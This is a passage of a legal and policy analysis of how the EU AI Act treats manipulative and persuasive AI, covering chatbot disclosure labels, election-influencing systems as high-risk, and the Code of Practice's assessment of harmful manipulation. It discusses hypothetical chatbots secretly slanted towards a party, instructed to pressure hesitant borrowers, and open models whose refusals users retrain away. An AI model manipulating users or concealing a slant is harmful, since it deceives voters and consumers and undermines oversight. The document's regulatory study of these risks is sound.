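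The duty has a large gap in elections because it binds only deployers. In its *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission accepts that someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media is outside the Act. A party's supporter might therefore be able to post an unlabelled fake recording of a rival candidate the night before a vote without breaching Article 50. Carrying the recording does not by itself make a platform a deployer. If a party orders an advertisement from an agency and has no say in how the agency uses AI, the agency, not the party, is the deployer and has to add the label.

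### AI-written text on matters of public interest

Deployers must label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include politics and consumer safety. Text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. The European Commission says a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user is not published. Chatbot answers to individual voters' questions about a party therefore don't need this label, even if a million voters get answers that lean the same way. The duty also excludes most advertising copy, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

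AI-generated text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system doesn't qualify. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. The public should also be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

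Both newspapers and political parties can meet these conditions. For example, a party that uses AI to write an attack on a rival's tax plans can publish the text without a label if its policy staff check the facts and the party takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer has to check accuracy but doesn't have to be neutral.

Freshfields notes that the code requires deployers to document how they organise such reviews, but not to record each one. An authority may therefore struggle to show that nobody properly read a particular article.

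### The guidelines and the code

The European Commission approved the final text of its transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began. Like the Article 5 guidelines, they are not binding.

The code became final on 10 June 2026. It covers marking and labelling but not the chatbot notice, so providers choose their own method for that. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Authorities will therefore focus on whether signatories follow it. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods work and can expect more requests for information. The Commission says a company can sign the section for providers, the section for deployers or both, but can't pick individual commitments.

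On 18 November 2026 the European Commission listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed as providers. xAI, which developed Grok, is not on the list, but Article 50 still applies to it. Signatories of the deployers' section include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the advertising group Dentsu, but no recognisable political party.

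### What a chatbot can keep to itself

The chatbot notice has to disclose only what the European Commission calls the system's "artificial, non-human nature". Neither Article 50 nor the guidelines require a chatbot to reveal a political slant, a commission on the products it recommends or a strategy for persuading a particular user. The Commission leaves disclosures that don't concern AI to other laws, including consumer law, which can require traders to reveal paid promotion.

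The lender's chatbot would therefore give complete notice by saying "You are talking to an AI", even if the lender had told it to mention eviction whenever a customer hesitated. The notice would not warn the customer about that instruction, though the bans and other laws would still apply to the lender's conduct.

The guidance on AI agents comes closest to a duty to disclose interests. The European Commission says that an agent which makes bookings, negotiates or buys things must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. An agent that contacted voters for a party would have to name the party. However, Article 50 itself mentions only disclosing that people are interacting with AI, so a court might not accept the additional requirement. The requirement also does little to expose conflicts of interest. An agent that books a flight could truthfully say it is acting for the traveller without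 mentioning that the airline pays its provider a commission.

Another passage in the guidelines covers how providers should disclose that a system is AI. It tells them to inform people in a way that avoids "any risks of deception or manipulation". An authority might cite this passage to support a broader duty, but it would be a stretch to read it as requiring providers to disclose everything that might influence the chatbot's answers.

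### Whether a label makes AI less persuasive

The European Commission wants the chatbot notice to help people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust the answers. This assumes that people respond differently when they know they are dealing with AI. Experimental evidence suggests that knowing this hardly changes how people respond to written political arguments.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers randomly told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

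The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label, which was far from statistically significant. The effect was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but that difference wasn't significant either. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why the label had no significant effect.

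The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, since its margin of error includes a reduction in the effect of up to 1.7 points, or a little under a fifth. Older participants did react about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

The study's design may also have favoured the AI. The label called the model an "expert", which is more flattering than anything Article 50 requires. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, which gave readers less reason to distrust the text. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that a label would matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals than for the evidence-based arguments they used. They collected the answers in July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. Participants also read a single message, whereas a chatbot can answer objections.

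Experiments with conversations offer less direct evidence. In the 2025 election studies, chatbots changed participants' views even though participants knew they were talking to an AI. But the studies had no comparison group that didn't know, so they don't show whether disclosure weakened the effect.

If the notice reveals too little, the law could also require companies to disclose their commercial interests. In the book experiment, however, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce how often shoppers chose sponsored books. A fuller notice would give shoppers information they are entitled to, but it might not change what many of them buy.

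### Other reasons to label AI

Labels can be useful even if they don't make an argument less convincing. Gallegos and colleagues point out that labels may help people decide what to read and limit the spread of AI-generated material. Some people don't want to discuss their vote with a machine, however good its arguments are.

Disclosure matters most when bots pose as people. If 500 enthusiastic comments under a candidate's video come from bots, a voter who knows this will not mistake them for popular support. Experiments on the persuasiveness of a single message don't measure this benefit. However, someone who uses bots to fake a crowd is unlikely to label them voluntarily.

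The European Commission also hopes that labels will protect trust in information generally. Labels could backfire if people assume that a human made anything without one, because some AI content is exempt. An AI-written article needs no label after a proper review, and neither does a deepfake that someone shares in a purely personal capacity.

The case for machine-readable marks is stronger, because they don't depend on readers noticing anything. The largest platforms and search engines can use them to find AI-generated content and assess the risks it poses to elections, and researchers can use them to study a campaign. But a researcher who finds 10,000 marked posts praising one candidate will know only that AI produced them, and will still have to find out who was behind them. The European Commission says that providers should not process information about the content's creator for marking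 and detection, for data protection reasons. Posts shorter than about 150 words may also carry no watermark.

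## The high-risk rules for systems meant to influence elections

From 2 December 2027, a political party that builds a chatbot to win votes will have to test, document and register it as a high-risk system, in addition to telling people that it is a machine. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes in point 8(b) AI systems intended for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum or the voting behaviour" of individuals. Because this rule depends on the provider's intention, it covers a canvassing bot that persuades nobody but may not cover a general chatbot that changes many votes.

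The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, contains the most detailed interpretation of these rules. Even the final version, which the European Partnership for Democracy expects by the end of 2026, will not be binding.

### What point 8(b) covers

The high-risk rules cover a system if its intended purpose is to influence an election or people's voting behaviour, and if people are directly exposed to its output. The European Commission reads "voting behaviour" as including whether people vote at all, so the rules cover a bot that discourages a rival's supporters from turning out. They apply to local, regional, national and European elections, regardless of whether a party, an advocacy group or a newspaper uses the system.

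The Commission gives three examples: software that targets political advertisements, chatbots that argue for a candidate or policy on behalf of political actors, and AI tools that match voters to parties. A traditional online questionnaire with fixed scoring is not an AI system, so the Act does not apply to it.

The system must also be linked to a vote. A chatbot that argues for a universal basic income would be covered if its provider built it for a referendum on the subject, but probably not if no vote is expected.

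### Campaign tools that voters never see

Point 8(b) excludes tools whose output does not reach voters directly, such as software that schedules rallies, assigns volunteers or predicts which past donors will give again. The European Commission also considers a system outside the rule if it drafts slogans and messages that a party reviews and delivers itself.

The exclusion leaves out a good deal of persuasion. In the *Science* experiments, a single written message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. A party could send such messages to a million voters without using a high-risk system, as long as its staff reviewed and sent them. This review is a reasonable ground for the exclusion, because staff can catch a false claim before voters read it.

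The exclusion probably stops applying if the party connects the drafting tool to software that sends the messages automatically. The Commission treats linked components with a common high-risk purpose as one system so that providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts.

Software that analyses voters is harder to classify. The Commission excludes systems that sociological agencies use only to inform the public or other interested parties. The European Partnership for Democracy wants such analysis covered whenever its results are used directly in messages to voters. That clarification would be sensible because the same software can serve both a university study and a targeting campaign.

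### Why "intended" decides the matter

A provider's own documents and marketing determine a system's intended purpose, so a bot that a company advertises as a way to win over undecided voters is high-risk regardless of its results. A social network's general recommender system is not high-risk, although the European Commission accepts that it can influence political opinions.

The rule therefore works less well against a company that secretly slants its chatbot towards its own politics than against providers who are open about their aims. Although an authority could point out that the Commission looks at a system's "underlying objectives", the Act's definition refers to what the provider has specified, and owners who hide a slant from users are unlikely to write it into the technical documentation.

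General-purpose chatbots are the most important uncertain case, and the European Commission's draft treats them inconsistently. In its general principles, the Commission says that a provider who presents a system as useful for almost anything must consistently exclude high-risk uses. Otherwise, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or advertising promote them. On this reading, a chatbot marketed as able to answer any question could be high-risk if it also recommends political parties.

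In the part on elections, however, the Commission says the rule covers only systems "specifically intended" to affect voters' choice or turnout. A general-purpose system is outside the rule, it says, if it has sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about the election. The European Partnership for Democracy infers that a chatbot without such safeguards may count as a voter advice tool. The Partnership welcomes this but complains that the point is hard to find in the text, and asks the Commission to state which safeguards are enough.

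A provider could challenge the Commission's reading in court. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, as use outside the intended purpose, so foreseeable requests for voting advice don't show that the provider intended the system to give it. An authority could answer that a company that invites every kind of question has specified a very broad purpose. It could add that if providers could avoid the rule by not mentioning elections, the most widely used chatbots would escape it while a small voter advice website had to comply. That is a good policy argument, but a court that kept closely to the words of point 8(b) could well side with the provider.

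If the Commission's interpretation stands, refusing to recommend a party will be much cheaper than meeting the high-risk rules, and most companies will presumably have their chatbots refuse. Refusals would prevent skewed recommendations like those in the Dutch test. They could also make chatbots evasive about useful questions, such as how two parties' housing plans differ. A fair comparison seems to qualify as objective information about parties, but the Commission's only example of such information is a reference to the parties' official websites.

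### Exemptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that has only a minor role. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The European Commission gives the example of software that checks the tone of campaign texts people have already written. A persuasion bot does none of these things, because it conducts the conversation itself. Its provider also cannot get an exemption merely by requiring a human supervisor.

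A system can't be exempt if it profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as people's interests, preferences or likely behaviour. The Commission expects this to rule out exemptions for many systems that target political advertisements. A canvassing bot would also be profiling if it used a voter's answers to work out which argument will appeal to them, at least if the data can be linked to that person. Simply sorting people by age isn't necessarily profiling.

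Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must record their reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can re-examine the decision and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### When a party becomes the provider

Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If a political party subscribes to a vendor's customer-service chatbot and then instructs it to persuade visitors to vote for the party, the party goes from being a deployer to being the provider of a high-risk system. A party can also become a provider by putting its own name on a finished canvassing bot or substantially modifying one.

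The vendor is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but the amended article, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires it to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the party access for testing. The vendor has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many vendors will presumably do so, which would leave the party responsible for software it can't properly inspect.

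A party that builds its bot on another company's model is better protected. That company must agree in writing on what information, access and help it will provide, even if it generally bans high-risk uses. It can still refuse to supply campaigns. Under the AI Omnibus, a breach of either duty can now lead to a fine.

### What the duties would change for a persuasion bot

High-risk status doesn't make a persuasion bot unlawful. The European Commission calls political influence a legitimate activity if it complies with other laws, and the bot may still argue for one side. *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, lists duties including risk management, human oversight and registration. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organisation, also mentions quality management and a compliance assessment before launch.

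| Duty | Who has it | What it would mean for a party's persuasion bot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Testing for risks such as invented claims about rivals or wrong polling dates, and reducing them |
| Data governance | Provider | Checking training and test data for errors and bias |
| Logging | Provider and deployer | Keeping automatic records that help to trace what went wrong |
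| Instructions | Provider | Telling the party that uses the bot about its limits and known risks |
| Human oversight | Provider and deployer | Enabling trained staff to monitor the bot and stop it |
| Quality management and conformity assessment | Provider | Setting up written procedures and checking compliance before launch |
| Registration | Provider | Adding the bot to an EU database, where journalists and rival parties could find it |
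| Informing affected people | Deployer | Probably nothing beyond the notice that the bot is AI |

Risk management would probably make the most difference. The party that launched its bot despite seeing it invent claims in testing probably did not breach the bans. But under the high-risk rules, the provider would have to address that known risk, and an authority would not need to show that any voter suffered significant harm.

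Human oversight would do less, because nobody can read 50,000 conversations as they happen. Staff would have to rely on samples, automatic alerts and the ability to switch the bot off.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it is unclear what this means for a system meant to persuade. The Commission says these systems should "perform accurately and as intended". These aims can conflict, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. A provider might report how well its bot represents a party's manifesto and leave out how often it is wrong about the opposition.

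The duty to inform affected people covers only systems that make or help make decisions about people, such as credit scoring. It does not cover a persuasion bot, which does not make decisions about voters. Most parties will also not have to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, because that duty mainly applies to public bodies and companies that provide public services. The Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

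The provider of a system meant to influence elections carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the system before launch. Technical standards would show providers what to aim for. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, but the rest were still in development, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service.

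### The elections that come before the rules

The Commission contributed to the postponement of these duties by missing its 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing classification guidelines. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how the delay helped speed the Omnibus through.

Several national elections are due during the postponement. Besides the French presidential election in spring 2027, Estonia is due to hold a parliamentary election in March, Finland in April, Spain by August, and Slovakia and Poland in the autumn. Italy must vote by late December 2027, which could be before or after the high-risk rules start to apply. Until then, parties in these countries can use persuasion bots without registering or testing them under those rules. The bans and the transparency duties still apply,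 as does the EU's separate regulation on political advertising.

The exemption for systems already on the market could extend the gap well beyond 2027. A vendor that launches a canvassing bot for the Polish campaign could still offer it for the 2029 European Parliament election if its design does not change significantly. Loading a new manifesto is probably not a significant change, but replacing the underlying language model probably is. Vendors will want newer models, so many older bots may lose the exemption before 2029. But the rule still gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid improvements that would count as significant changes.

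### No equivalent rule for purchases

Annex III has no entry for systems meant to influence what people buy. Its eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission describes the list of uses within these areas as exhaustive, and the AI Omnibus left it unchanged.

The closest entries concern credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Both cover decisions a company makes about a customer, not attempts to influence the customer's own decision.

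Sales systems that recognise emotions from biometric data could still be high-risk, because the Act lists that use. The Commission counts the way a person types as biometric data, so an assistant that detects a shopper's impatience from their keystrokes would be high-risk, unlike one that detects it from their words.

The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses to it, but only within the eight existing areas. It might be able to add chatbots that sell loans, because one of those areas covers access to essential services. Adding ordinary shopping assistants would need new legislation.

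## What makers of general-purpose models must do about manipulation

If a model is unusually persuasive or leans towards one party, every chatbot built on it may inherit the problem. The AI Act addresses this directly only for the most capable models. Their providers must assess whether the model could help somebody manipulate large numbers of people, and must keep that risk at an acceptable level, which they largely define themselves. Providers of other models must document their work but don't have to test how the model influences people.

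### Duties for every model

Article 53 sets out four duties for all providers of general-purpose models. The table follows the European Commission's current official text, *Article 53*.

| Duty | Who can see the result | What it could reveal about influence on users |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | The results of any bias or persuasion tests that the provider chose to run |
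| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Known limitations, perhaps including a known political leaning |
| Copyright policy | The Act does not require publication | Nothing |
| Summary of the training content | Everyone | Where the training material came from, but not what the model learned from it |

A lender building a loan adviser would want to know whether the model tends to favour well-known banks. Article 53 requires the model's provider to give the lender a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", so a provider that knew of such a tendency would almost certainly have to disclose it. But the article doesn't require providers to test for one, and a provider that has never done so has nothing to disclose.

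The public summary is even less useful. It may show that a model was trained on thousands of news sites, but much of a model's behaviour, including how persuasive it is, comes from later training.

### Which models carry systemic risk

Manipulation is an explicit concern only for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" required for this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code of Practice. That is a hundred times the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold for calling a model general-purpose. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model is an exception.

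The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A model can present systemic risk because of its capabilities or its reach in the EU market, according to a recital in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy of the Act's rules on models. The Commission could therefore designate a model with fairly modest capabilities if tens of millions of Europeans used it.

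Training compute is a poor guide to persuasiveness, since a small open-source model was as persuasive as GPT-4o. A campaign could use a similar model that falls far below the compute threshold, and the Commission is unlikely to designate a model that only one campaign uses.

Political slant may not count as a systemic risk under the Act. The Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A weak model can favour one party as easily as a strong one, so a provider could argue that slant falls outside the definition. The AI Office could answer that a more capable model can slant its answers more subtly and in front of more people. That is plausible, but nobody has tested the argument in court.

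### What Article 55 adds

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties. Three appear in *Article 55*, as reproduced on the data protection website RGPD. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also record serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The fourth duty is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion. Security matters for manipulation because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards and retrain it to persuade.

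Article 55 doesn't mention manipulation, but the Code of Practice, which provides the detail, covers it in the chapter on safety and security. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern the duties in Article 53. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code between July 2024 and July 2025, with more than 1,400 participants. According to the European Commission, the experts worked through over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops.

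### How the Code defines harmful manipulation

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition gives particular weight to conversations with several turns and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

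| | Ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Harmful manipulation in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An AI system | A model, and what people could do with it |
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting |
| Effect | A decision that people would not otherwise have taken | Distorted behaviour or beliefs |
| Scale | One person is enough | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
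| Harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | No fixed threshold; the provider estimates probability and severity |
| Consequence | The practice is illegal | The provider must keep the risk acceptable |

The Code covers much that the ban leaves out. A model that could shift the views of 5 million voters is a concern under the Code even if none of them suffers harm a court would call significant. The Code lists persuasion as one of the means, so the risk can arise without false statements. It is also enough under the Code for the model to change someone's beliefs, while the ban requires that the person act on them.

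Small effects on many people also count for more under the Code than under the ban. The ban probably doesn't cover the shopping assistant that takes €12 from each of 10 million users, but under the Code the number of users is part of what makes the risk serious. The definition mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights but not consumers, so a provider may well concentrate on elections. However, the word "behaviour" in the definition is broad enough to include buying things, and the AI Office would have good grounds to object if a provider ignored commercial manipulation altogether.

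The words "strategic" and "targeting" narrow the definition because they suggest a plan, and the Dutch test of voting advice found no sign of one. Secretly training a model to favour one party would fit the definition quite well. If the model's owner does this, the Code has a practical gap, because the company that assesses the risk is also its source.

### From risk scenarios to a release decision

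Before releasing a new model, a signatory must have a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits systemic risks. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework internally, and must review it at least once a year. The company then works through the following steps for each risk.

The company describes scenarios in which the harm might come about. For example, a foreign government might use the model to hold a million conversations with voters before a referendum, or a fraudster might use it to win a central banker's trust. Samwald and colleagues require an "appropriate" number of scenarios but don't prescribe any. The later tests build on these scenarios, so a company that imagines only foreign propaganda may never test what happens when a retailer tells the model to talk customers out of cheaper products.

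The company evaluates the model by gathering published research and other general evidence, then testing the model itself. The Code lists possible methods, including sets of questions, simulations, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps the people who use it. It doesn't require any particular method for testing manipulation, so a company need not run experiments on real people. But the company must show that its results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, which is difficult if its only evidence comes from one model persuading another.

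The tests must bring out the model's full ability, and testers must be as skilled as the people likely to misuse it. This matters for persuasion because a tester who only told the small open-source model to be convincing would have missed how persuasive it became once a second model selected its replies.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. That is long enough to measure an immediate change of opinion, but not how much of the change lasts until an election six months later.

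Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. If the company searches early and still can't find qualified ones, it may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

**Acceptance.** The company next estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, using a number or a word such as "moderate". For harmful manipulation, the company must also define measurable levels of risk, called tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company applies a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

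The Code sets no figures for these tiers. A company could set a tier at the persuasiveness of a professional canvasser, which some chatbots already exceed, or at a much higher level that no chatbot has come near. It has to justify its choice to the AI Office, but two companies with equally persuasive models may reach different conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

Critics see this discretion as the system's main weakness. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety depends partly on judgements about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and calls for the EU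 to build the capacity to check them.

One reason to leave the tiers open is that nobody knows how many points of opinion change in an experiment would endanger a real election. Any figure in the Code would have been close to arbitrary and might have become outdated within a year. But these are better reasons for flexible limits than for letting each company set its own, and the AI Office could publish reference levels without waiting for a new law.

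If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it and assess the model again. It may have to restrict access or hold back the release. The Code's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. To limit manipulation, a company might train its model to refuse to write tailored messages to thousands of named voters, or look for accounts that run large numbers of near-identical political conversations.

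Manipulation is hard to mitigate because persuasion has many legitimate uses. A health authority promoting vaccination needs much the same skills from a model as a propagandist does. A provider could make its chatbot less persuasive by forcing it to write briefly and slowly, but would lose customers. Samwald and colleagues recognise the general problem and encourage methods that reduce a risk while preserving useful abilities.

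### What the AI Office learns before release

The company sets out its conclusions in a model report. There it justifies its decision to release the model and gives the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version.

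The report must also state the principles the model is meant to follow, how it should prioritise conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse to discuss. The company must include the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation begins. This disclosure could expose a deliberate slant, even though the Code doesn't define slant as a separate risk. An owner who had told the model to speak warmly of one party would have to show that instruction to the AI Office or conceal it. A slant that comes from training would be easier to hide because no single sentence would reveal it.

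Voters would probably not see any of this. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may remove commercially sensitive information.

### Monitoring and incident reports

A signatory must keep monitoring the model after release, including in any chatbot of its own that runs on the model. Possible methods include collecting user feedback, checking social media for patterns of use, and analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy. The signatory can see much less of what happens in chatbots that other businesses build. For example, it may never learn that a lender has instructed its chatbot to mention eviction.

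A company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against them for publishing unwelcome findings if they follow the agreed rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them.

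The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm:

| Harm involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

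The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must also report if it thinks the model is reasonably likely to have led to the harm. If a companion chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, for example, the company behind the model would have ten days to report it.

Election interference is not a separate category of reportable incident. If somebody used a model to deceive 200,000 voters about the polling date, the closest fit would be a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights. If the model were used to spread persuasive but lawful arguments, the company might have nothing to report, though it would have to consider what it had learned in its next risk assessment.

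### A shortcut for models no more dangerous than older ones

The Code reduces several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company doesn't need outside evaluators or have to publish a summary of its report. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also have no reason to foresee a materially different scenario or a materially greater risk.

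Any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. GPT-4.5, one of the models in the *Science* experiments, came out in February 2025. OpenAI could therefore argue that a new model no more persuasive than GPT-4.5 qualifies for the lighter treatment on manipulation, even though no company ever had to carry out the Code's full assessment of GPT-4.5. The experiments might give the AI Office grounds to object.

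### The dispute over which risks to assess

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The other three are attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale cyberattacks. The provider also lists other possible risks and works out which are systemic for its model. It must draw on examples that include risks to democratic processes, freedom of information and non-discrimination, and risks from false content.

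This division was controversial during the drafting. The third draft, from March 2025, presented the longer group as risks for providers to consider. Civil society organisations and several of the MEPs who had negotiated the Act objected that this made it optional to assess threats to democracy and fundamental rights. Recital 110 of the Act gives their objection some support, because it names negative effects on democratic processes among the possible systemic risks. Companies also have an incentive to assess few risks when they can choose which ones to assess.

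The case for a short list starts with the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination and false content also occur in much weaker models. Such risks are also hard to divide into measurable tiers, and other EU laws already cover some of them. Companies objected more broadly to the Code's scope. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025), though he didn't single out the list of risks.

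The final text is a compromise. Samwald and colleagues require every signatory to go through the longer list and describe to the AI Office how it did so, but the company still makes the first judgement about whether a risk is systemic. A company must therefore always assess the risk that someone will use its model to swing an election. The risk that a model accidentally steers centrist voters towards another party is more likely to belong to the second group, and a company could conclude that it isn't systemic.

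The critics have the better argument on elections, because a chatbot with tens of millions of users can affect a vote without anybody planning it, and the bans give voters little protection if that happens. The Commission may be interpreting the duties broadly. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it included both harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

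### What signing the Code changes

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. Article 55(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires a company that doesn't sign the Code to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. The company could, for example, use its own definition of manipulation and its own tests, if the Commission accepted them.

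Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance either. A recital of the AI Omnibus says that the codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, which would require the AI Office to start by assuming that a company following the Code complied with the Act. Harmonised European standards will give that presumption once they cover these duties. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding implementing act, so the Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

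Signatories face simpler oversight because the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. For the first year, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet fulfilled every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

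xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). For manipulation this makes no difference, since the rules on it are all in the chapter that xAI signed. Meta's refusal matters more. It can choose how to assess manipulation, and outsiders can't hold its methods against a public text that it has agreed to follow.

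### Older and open-source models

The extra time for older models, until 2 August 2027, covers GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were used in much of the experimental research on persuasion. It also covers later versions from the same training run, so a company could keep making an older model more persuasive until then without meeting the Article 55 duties. The AI Office could still enforce the bans if the company put the model into a manipulative chatbot.

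Open-source providers get a partial exemption. If anyone may use, modify and share a model, and the provider publishes its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the provider doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so an open model above the threshold has the same duties on manipulation as a closed one.

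Those duties are much harder to fulfil for an open model. Once people download it, the provider can't monitor their conversations, filter the answers or take the model back. Users can also train away its refusals. Samwald and colleagues therefore require safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them, taking into account how the provider releases the model. Nobody has a reliable way to do this for a model that people can freely retrain, so deciding whether to publish the parameters is probably the most important safeguard.

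### When a party or shop retrains a model

A political party might further train a rented or downloaded model on its speeches and most successful leaflets, and a shop might use transcripts of its best sales calls. This could make the model considerably more persuasive, but the party or shop is unlikely to become a model provider, because the extra training would fall far short of the Commission's one-third test.

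For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, a third of the original computation is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million words, or roughly 130 million tokens, would therefore take about 8 × 10^19 operations. The one-third limit is some 40,000 times that amount.

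The test makes sense for sparing small businesses the paperwork meant for companies like OpenAI, but it works badly for persuasion, because a little well-chosen training can change how a model argues. The party is still responsible for its chatbot as a system, under the bans now and the high-risk rules from December 2027, but it doesn't have to assess the retrained model under Article 55. That duty stays with the original provider, which must allow for foreseeable retraining in its tests but may never see the party's version.

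## How model makers test for harmful manipulation

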